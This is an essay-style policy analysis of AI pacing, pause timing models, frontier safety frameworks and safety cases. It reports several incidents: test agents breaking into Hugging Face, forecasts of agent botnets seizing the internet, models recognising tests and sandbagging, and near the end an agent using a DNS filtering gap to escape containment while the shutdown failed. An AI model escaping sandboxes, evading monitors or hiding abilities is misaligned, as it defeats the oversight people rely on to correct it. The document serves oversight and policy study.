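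Changing course has been getting harder. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has described the industry's trillion-dollar spending on data centres as a bet on recursive self-improvement that today's revenue cannot justify, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. Investors who have made such a bet have a strong reason to oppose a slowdown. Replacing soldiers with AI could also remove a check on governments, because, as Amodei points out, trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to refuse an unlawful order.

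Switching the AI off for a day to see what stops would measure dependence better than counting users. A hospital could do this with its scheduling system, and an AI company could ask a team to fix a fault without AI. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks "and I don't understand why". If many engineers are in that position, a company may find it hard to shut down the model it most needs to investigate.

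This process would continue during a pause, possibly faster, because businesses find it easier to build around a model that is not about to change. Anthropic expects major economic changes even if capability stays at today's level. But a pause would ease the other half of Collingridge's dilemma by giving people time to learn what existing models do before stronger ones arrive.

### Options close before any disaster

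Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who plan around the day AI seizes power will plan too late. In his view, the date that matters is when they can no longer significantly reduce the risk. He called this the point of no return, and it could come years before any takeover.

He gave three examples. In one, a company has safely contained a superhuman AI but does not know how to align it, while competitors are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, fairly weak AI systems are making so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. In all three, an ordinary observer might not notice anything wrong.

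A commenter objected that a point of no return is not a fact about the world in the way that a takeover would be, since when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball depends on how strong a net you have. Kokotajlo agreed that the date depends on what a particular group of people can do, and his post had already allowed that influence might fade over several years instead of vanishing in a day. Another commenter noted that time also helps, because people who are now acting blindly will know more later.

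A government could list the measures it might want and ask how long each would still work, rather than look for a single date for losing control. It can no longer require pre-release tests once a model is out, or keep the model's weights secret once someone has published or stolen them. An agreement among frontier developers gets harder to reach with every new company that catches up. A law might remain possible for much longer, though a powerful industry could make it harder to pass. A pause in training would keep some of these options open, but lobbying and the spread of existing models would continue to close others.

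### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI grows stronger.

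This is a forecast of what such a group could do if it became more capable and stayed about as misaligned as the agents in July, not a prediction that the attack will happen. People might recover from such an attack, though with great losses. But an attacker that kept control of that many computers would be very hard to shut down, so the forecast is directly relevant to how long people can still control advanced AI.

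The benchmark scores support Amodei's claim about speed. Claude Fable 5 was close to the long-run trend when it scored 162 in June. Its successor scored 174 five months later, a rise of nearly 12 points when the trend predicted about 6. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, and two models are too few to establish a trend, but the jump is large enough to take seriously.

The cause of the 2026 jump is less clear. Progress has sped up before without much help from AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around when developers began to focus on reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A new method or a large increase in spending could explain the 2026 jump too.

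Google DeepMind's safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), contradicted Amodei's explanation in October. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

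On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

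The two statements may both be true. Most of the Gemini 4 releases came after the work that the safety report assessed. The term "end-to-end" also matters, because speeding up one step of a project doesn't shorten the others. If writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64% of its former time. Even instant coding would only cut this to 60%, because the rest of the time is spent on work such as running experiments and deciding what to try next.

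Release dates are weak evidence of self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google cited its pace of releases, four small Flash models in 106 days, as a sign of self-improvement. At the time, according to Fortune, its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and its best model ranked tenth on one index. Google also has a reason to overstate self-improvement, which appeals to investors, and a reason to understate it in safety reports, which are more reassuring without it.

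Anthropic has reported very fast gains on tasks with a clear goal. When asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. In another experiment, AI agents tried to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost through weak supervision, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

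Choosing the goal is harder. Anthropic showed its models 129 research sessions in which a person had gone off course, and asked them what to do next. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic picked only sessions where the person had erred, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The company argues that Claude may not need better judgement, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

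### Why some people expect control to last

Progress could slow before people lose control. Anthropic says this could happen if good research judgement turns out to need a new idea, or if chips and electricity run short, though it considers this unlikely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) provides some evidence for such a limit. It introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which models struggled to learn from experience. Researchers rely on learning from failed attempts, so an AI that cannot do this well would need people to keep correcting it.

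In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which it gains when people connect it to things that matter. They argue that this happens slowly because organisations have to change how they work and regulators often insist on caution. They expect a system that misunderstands its instructions to fail at small tasks long before anyone trusts it with large ones. In the meantime, people can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off, as they do with other unreliable technology.

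This argument is good for a bank or hospital deciding when to adopt AI, but weaker for AI companies, where the serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before any customer had decided to trust the model. The agents reached outside systems because someone had left a way out or because they found one. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would still help, but only if the companies apply them to their own experiments as strictly as a cautious customer would.

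### Which observations would tell these views apart

It should be possible to settle some of the disagreement within a year. The scores in the first row below are projections of the Epoch index from November 2026 at different rates.

| What to observe | If AI is increasingly driving its own progress | If the jump in 2026 had another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Best Epoch index score in November 2027 | Above 200, if the pace since June continues or increases | About 188 if the old pace resumes from 174; about 181 if scores return to the old trend line |
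| Capability gained for the same computing power | Rises faster with each new model | Rises no faster than before, with extra gains following extra spending |
| Matched research projects with and without AI tools | Whole projects finish several times faster with AI | Coding is faster, but projects finish only a little sooner |
| Repeated attempts at an unfamiliar problem | Models learn from their failures and need less direction | Models repeat mistakes until a person steps in |

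No single row would be decisive. A new training method could also produce a score above 200, so the comparison of projects would be stronger evidence, but only the companies can run it on their own frontier work. Capability is also outpacing the tests designed to measure it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Mythos Preview's sixteen-hour tasks were already near the limit of what the evaluator METR could measure. Epoch AI checks for acceleration on four measures, including its own index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics tests, which reduces the risk of being misled by one outdated benchmark.

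Amodei's forecast about control needs its own test, because faster progress alone would not prove it right. Evaluators would give a large group of agents an isolated copy of a computer network and see whether they can seize it and hold it against human defenders. They would also need to know whether newer agents still attack targets that nobody asked them to attack. If the agents can take and hold the network and still attack unprompted, the sceptics would have to rely almost entirely on containment. If September 2027 passes without an attack, we will still know little about who was right, because the agents may have been incapable of one, well behaved, or well contained.

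## When a delay is worth its cost

A delay gives people more time to prepare for very capable AI, but an extra year may help a great deal or not at all. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what this depends on.

### A model of extra time

Let R be the risk of a catastrophic loss of control if nobody prepares, and let W be the number of years left in the window. Preparation has no effect during its start-up lag of L years. After that it cuts the remaining risk at a rate k, so the risk when the window closes is:

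Risk = R × e^(−k × max(0, W − L))

The last part, max(0, W − L), is the useful preparation time, which is zero if the window closes before the lag ends. The examples below set R at 30% and k at 0.3 a year, so each year of useful preparation removes about 26% of the remaining risk.

A pause of d years may add less than d years to the window, because control can keep weakening during the pause. If it weakens at c times its usual speed, the window grows from W to W + (1 − c)d years. c is 0 if the pause stops everything that erodes control, but it might be close to 1 if the pause stops only releases and training continues in private. If less careful developers pull ahead during the pause, c can exceed 1, in which case the pause shortens the window.

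| Start-up lag (L) | Window (W) | Pause (d) | Slippage (c) | Risk without the pause | Risk with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2 years | 1 year | 0 | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| 0 years | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 | 16.5% | 14.2% |
| 0 years | 2 years | 1 year | 1 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 0 years | 2 years | 1 year | 1.5 | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| 0 years | 10 years | 1 year | 0 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 years | 1 year | 1 year | 0 | 30% | 30% |
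| 3 years | 1 year | 3 years | 0 | 30% | 22.2% |

When preparation works at once and two years remain, a complete one-year pause lowers the risk by 4.3 percentage points. The reduction is about half as large if control keeps slipping at half speed, and the pause does harm if less careful developers pull ahead. With ten years left, the same pause lowers the risk by only 0.4 points, because preparation would already have removed most of it.

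If one year is left and preparation takes three years to take effect, a one-year pause does not reduce the risk, because the window still closes a year too early. A second year of pause doesn't help either. A third year cuts the risk by 7.8 points, and a fourth cuts it by another 5.8.

A delay is most useful when there isn't already plenty of time and it gives preparations the extra time they need to start working. Judging by how long similar changes took in other industries, a one-year pause could be long enough for AI companies to get a stop rule and an incident reporting system working. It would do little by itself to change what engineers do without being told, which probably takes three to ten years.

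Because nobody knows how long the window is, short pauses have some value even when the lag is long. Suppose the lag is three years and the window is equally likely to last one year or four. The average risk is 26.1%, and a complete one-year pause cuts it to 23.2%. The whole reduction comes from the case in which the window would have lasted four years without the pause.

The model treats preparation as one activity with one lag, whereas a company would take many measures at once. It keeps k constant, although safety work may get harder once researchers have solved the easy problems, or easier once they have better AI models to study. It also assumes that people use the extra time well, and it leaves out the cost of the delay.

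### How much delay a pause produces

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated how long several proposals would delay dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks while the company's other research continues. The group's modelling suggests that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. In the model above, c would be about 0.94.

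Under a proposed waiting period, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, more capable model to improve future models. Lifland estimates that if companies applied this rule to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks if it stayed in force throughout.

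Cutting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would gain about a year. They expect a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable system of limits. The model above does not include this use of a pause. Even a year that is too short for preparation to work can be valuable if governments use it to agree on a longer delay.

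All these figures come from one group's forecasts and are very uncertain. The ranking is easier to believe than the exact numbers, because a company that postpones one training run can move its researchers and computers to other work.

### What people would do with the time

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how to solve alignment.

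He thinks the situation has changed because current models do many of the things that worry researchers, who can now study the causes and test remedies. He believes that if slowing down gave developers even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the model's terms, k was close to zero in 2023 and is now high.

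The recent work on blackmail in fictional dilemmas supports him, since researchers needed a model capable of blackmail to learn which training prevents it. But his argument applies more to alignment research than to safety habits. A company didn't need an advanced model or a pause to set up a trusted reporting system in 2023, and one that started then could be past its start-up lag by now. The argument for starting early is therefore stronger than the argument for having paused.

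In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists three abilities developers need: to make new capabilities safe, to judge how risky they are, and to hold back when safety requires it. A well-used delay could improve all three. Researchers could find better training methods, evaluators could build tests that models do not recognise as tests, and managers could practise stopping a project, which would make the next delay easier.

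One or two years may not be enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the work. k would have to be about 0.55 for two extra years to cut the risk to a third, which is nearly twice the rate in the example. At the example's rate, cutting the risk from 30% to 1% would take more than eleven useful years.

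Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk needs to be. A delay of one or two years could greatly reduce a risk and still leave it far too high. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further than in his earlier essay and says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic's own researchers do not fully understand why their best alignment training works, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate how much two more years of it would achieve.

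Amodei also considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. He wants companies to slow down instead. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 kilometres an hour in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

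A developer who slows down may notice a warning sign in time, just as a driver who slows down in fog has more time to see a hazard. But this depends on someone watching for warning signs and being free to slow or stop development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should regulate its own speed, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may well spend the extra time on its next product.

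### Work that more people cannot speed up

Hiring more people speeds up only some kinds of preparation. A safety team that needs to test forty training methods can hire more researchers and test all the methods at once. But if it has to train a model, watch how it behaves for six months, and use the results to design the next attempt, four rounds take two years however many people it hires. More staff could try more variations in each round, but they couldn't start the next round until they had the results of the previous one.

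In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that work that takes many successive steps has to begin early, as does work that helps later work, such as training researchers and choosing a direction for the field. Work on the details of a particular danger is usually better done late, when people can see what the danger looks like. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a good reason to leave detailed alignment research until late. Safety habits should start early, because they form step by step and everything later depends on them.

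*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment itself needs 10 to 30 years of research that can't be done in parallel. If so, neither a larger budget nor a two-year delay would be nearly enough. Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers suggest that AI could shorten the steps that consist of thinking and writing code. It would shorten other steps much less. For example, the nuclear industry's chief executives heard their plants' safety grades only once a year, and having five times as many inspectors would not have given them five years of experience in a single year.

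Spending money well also takes time. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. If this happens by 2027, philanthropists probably can't spend tens of billions of dollars usefully, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. The effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

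Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if the critical period is two to ten years away. If it comes sooner, much of the effort arrives too late, and if it comes later, governments and others have longer to deal with the problem themselves. Within this range, people who can start useful work immediately matter most when the period is close to two years away, and funders matter most when it is closer to ten.

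The model gives a similar range. A small increase in k reduces the risk most when the useful preparation time is 1/k years, or about 3.3 years in the example. With a lag of up to three years, the window is roughly three to six years. The match is partly luck, because the value of k is invented. But the model does show that a delay reduces the risk most just as the lag is ending, while extra effort reduces it most a few years later.

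### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyses when to delay in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary human mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

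The analysis considers only people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

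Waiting makes sense if safety work reduces the risk faster than people die in the meantime. The table lists some of the delays that maximise life expectancy in Bostrom's basic model.

| Yearly cut in the risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
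| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Waits are longest when safety work reduces the risk fairly slowly. If the work cuts the risk quickly, it is soon done, and if it achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait. For an initial risk of 30% and a k of 0.3, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 4.6 years, which lowers the risk to 7.5%. But his model lets someone choose the launch date, whereas the window for controlling AI closes whether or not people are ready. If that window lasts only two years, waiting 4.6 years would require a complete pause of about 2.6 years.

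Bostrom's basic model probably overstates the loss of life from a short wait. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, based on 40 remaining years of life. The actual rate is about 0.8% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today are young enough to have low death rates for some time. If the model instead starts with the actual rate and raises it slightly as today's population ages, the best wait in the same example increases from 4.6 years to about eight.

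The later models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allow the speed of safety work to vary. They assume slow progress before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, followed by a burst once researchers have the actual system to study. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is often either 3.6 months or 1.3 years, exactly when the models assume that progress slows. The best length therefore depends heavily on untested assumptions.

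Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly, then be ready to pause before using it widely. The general point is convincing, because researchers learn more from the system they are worried about than from a weaker one. But a late pause works only if someone recognises the right moment and is able to stop. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares late pausing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if developers know exactly when to stop, they may be less able to do so than they expected.

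The testing incidents of 2026 showed that the time between building a system and using it widely is not safe in itself. A pause of 3.6 months would be much too short to build a safety culture, so companies would need staff already used to reporting bad results and managers already used to acting on them. A late pause may be the best time for technical work, but it depends on institutional work started years earlier.

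The results depend most on whose interests are counted. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, ignores much of what living people want beyond their own well-being, and never mentions their consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. By Bostrom's arithmetic, it would also be worth killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, since this raises the average from 40 years to 42. Most people would reject that trade, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such decisions.

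Bostrom's paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work and does not claim to settle what governments should do. Its calculations do show that delay harms people who are old or ill now. If extinction would also prevent billions of future lives, the best delay is much longer.

### Waiting to learn more

A delay can be valuable even if nobody makes the AI safer in the meantime, because people may find out whether it was already safe. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, using the example of building on wild land. If a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, so waiting can be right even when acting now looks profitable on average.

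Suppose that a company believes a new model is 90% likely to be safe. Releasing a safe model is worth 100 units, and releasing a dangerous one costs 500. Releasing it now is worth 40 units on average (90 minus 50). If the company waits a year, a safe model is worth only 90, but the company can run a test first:

- **The test never makes a mistake.** The company releases only safe models, and waiting is worth 81 units.
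- **The test catches half of the dangerous models.** Waiting is worth 56 units, still more than releasing now.
- **The company releases the model whatever the test shows.** Waiting is worth 31 units, so the delay has only cost money.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a larger version of this calculation. The initial risk is at one of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, but the decision-maker doesn't know which. They run an imperfect test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years, because the decision-maker can stop waiting once the results are good.

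The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed date. Bostrom warns that testing is useful only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. Safety culture affects the value of a delay most directly by influencing whether they do so. At a company that explains away bad results, a year of testing resembles the third case in the example.

A real test may catch few dangerous models, because models can recognise tests or may have trained on similar ones. In the example, if the test catches only one dangerous model in ten, waiting is worth 36 units, which is less than releasing at once. Improving the tests can raise the value of a pause as much as lengthening the pause can.

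### What a delay costs

The largest harm from a delay is probably that people receive AI's benefits later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Around 62 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, and losing control of it would kill everyone, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of losing control by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many living people as it let die.

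In the earlier example with two years left, a complete one-year pause cuts the risk by 4.3 percentage points, the equivalent of about 350 million lives. With ten years left, it cuts the risk by only 0.4 points, or about 32 million lives, and fails the test. Both sides of this comparison rest on extreme assumptions, since AI would not save everyone who dies in a given year and people might survive a loss of control. If AI would have prevented only one death in ten, the pause would pass the test even with ten years left.

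*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates risks that build up every year, such as nuclear war, from the one-off risk of creating superintelligent AI. A safe superintelligence might remove the first kind, so delaying it leaves people exposed to those risks for longer. The paper guesses that a year of alignment research would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020), it finds that a year's exposure to asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers adds only 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk, and nuclear war adds about 0.001.

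Engineered diseases are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord put the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30, or roughly 0.03 percentage points a year. This is still far below the guessed benefit of a year's delay, but existing AI systems could raise the risk. Forethought expects the years just before superintelligence to be unusually dangerous, with higher risks of engineered pandemics and great-power war. A long pause at that stage would prolong the danger, unless governments used it to improve their defences.

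Economists have not agreed on how to weigh the losses from delay against the risks of AI. Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives, because people who are already rich still value living longer.

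A pause can also make later progress more sudden. Suppose companies stop training for two years while the computing power available for a single training run keeps tripling every year. The first run after the pause could be nine times as large as the last one before it. The new model might be far more capable than any that people had studied, and they would have had no practice with models in between. If progress quickly made up half of the lost time, a one-year pause would gain only six months, as in the mathematical model when c is 0.5. Limiting the size of training runs after the pause would reduce the jump.

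Some people fear the opposite problem, that AI development would never recover. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on continued investment, which would be hard to restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that a permanent stop is unlikely because people would not forget about something so valuable. Grace also thinks that regulating too little would be far worse than regulating too much. Grace's view seems more plausible for a pause of a year or two. The two fears are also partly incompatible, since chips won't pile up for long if investors have stopped paying for them.

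Delay also carries political risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Badly written rules may produce paperwork instead of safety, and an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) regards halting AI and then resuming in a worse position as a blunder. Leicht prefers pacing, which lets governments adjust the speed of development as their ability to cope changes. Pacing avoids some of the shock of stopping and restarting, but it is harder to define than a pause, and a company can more easily claim to be doing it. Both pauses and pacing need terms that outsiders can check, including what has to improve before development speeds up again.

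## Company rules for acting before alignment is solved, and the authority to stop

A frontier developer cannot guarantee that its next model will be safe, but it can commit in advance to having specified safeguards in place, or stopping work, if the model shows a certain dangerous ability. Most safety frameworks are built around this kind of promise, called an if-then commitment. Making it early helps because managers do not yet have a finished model, a launch date and a rival's announcement to weigh against it.

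METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Nine contain capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to tests that bring out a model's full abilities. Without that commitment, a company could comply with its own framework while testing poorly, since weak tests rarely reveal that a model has crossed a threshold.

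### One rule, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with basic relevant training) "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021.

Suppose OpenAI asks eighty novices to plan a dangerous procedure, half of them with the model's help, and experts judge the plans. Of the 40 people who use the model, 14 produce a workable plan, compared with 8 of the 40 who don't. People could disagree about whether that is "meaningful" help, and in groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its own framework because people's understanding of the risks is still changing. That is reasonable, since a precise number chosen in 2023 might have measured the wrong thing, but a loose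 threshold also makes it easier for anyone who wants to release a model to argue that it falls below the threshold.

If the novices succeed at the test, the model has the ability, but if they fail, the model may lack it, the testers may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. A company may also test too rarely. If it tests only at the start and end of a three-month training run, a model that crosses the threshold in the second week will train for about eleven more weeks before anyone notices.

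A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, this committee can require further safeguards, and the company must consider only its mission in safety decisions. But the leaders who decide first are also responsible for revenue, and the company is preparing to go public. To require further safeguards, the committee would have to overrule them on a product they want to release.

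If the model has reached High, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For example, it might train the model to refuse certain questions, or give access only to biologists it has vetted. At Critical, it must have safeguards in place even during development. However exact the earlier steps are, work stops only if the company's leaders judge the safeguards insufficient.

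The company can also change the rule. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and stopped tracking persuasion as one of its severe risks. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2025) that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models were getting closer to posing them.

### Safety cases, from release to training

A threshold rule allows work to continue unless a test finds danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe enough. According to *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, each case applies to a given operational context, so a case for a chatbot wouldn't cover the same model once it could send emails.

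A simple safety case for a training run might rest on three claims: the model cannot reach the internet, a monitor will detect it if it does, and somebody will then stop it in time. The evidence might be test attacks on the network, staged escapes to test the monitor, and timed drills. If one claim is false, readers can see what depended on it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat safety cases as arguments about deployment. OpenAI extended the idea to training on September 28, 2026. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This covers the stage at which the year's serious incidents happened. The guidelines have three parts, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes in detail:

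- **Technical safeguards.** Developers look for flaws in the training tasks that would reward cheating, and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They also keep attacking their own sandboxes (sealed environments in which models run), store records that nobody can alter, and monitor the model as it works. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
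- **Operational guidelines.** Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case and for the response to incidents, and this counts in performance reviews.
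- **Investigations of misalignment incidents.** Researchers run experiments to find out how the bad behaviour arose. Staff can apply to see the original records, and the company publishes its conclusions and tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

The dissent report resembles an official devil's advocate, who usually has little effect. It is more likely to have an effect because the training team must reply and each person with a veto can read both sides. The performance reviews could backfire if they cut a manager's bonus whenever an incident occurs, since she would then have a reason to hope that nobody reports one. They would work better if they were based on how she responded to incidents rather than how many she had.

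OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Evidence about an AI model may no longer hold after another month of training, whereas aircraft engineers can bend one wing until it breaks and learn something about every other wing of that design.

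### What happened when OpenAI stopped

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed the development of its most capable models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might be that capable, and from then on it applied its strictest safeguards without waiting for proof.

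The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it isolated its test environments more strongly and redesigned its network so that compromising one part would not be enough to reach the internet. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the pause slowed this research less than the rest.

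OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unresolved doubt is therefore now a reason to stop, the opposite of how engineers' doubts were treated the night before the Challenger launch. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

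Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She argued that pacing should give a company enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than impose a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify.

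The next test came a month later, on September 20, when an OpenAI agent was working on a research question with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

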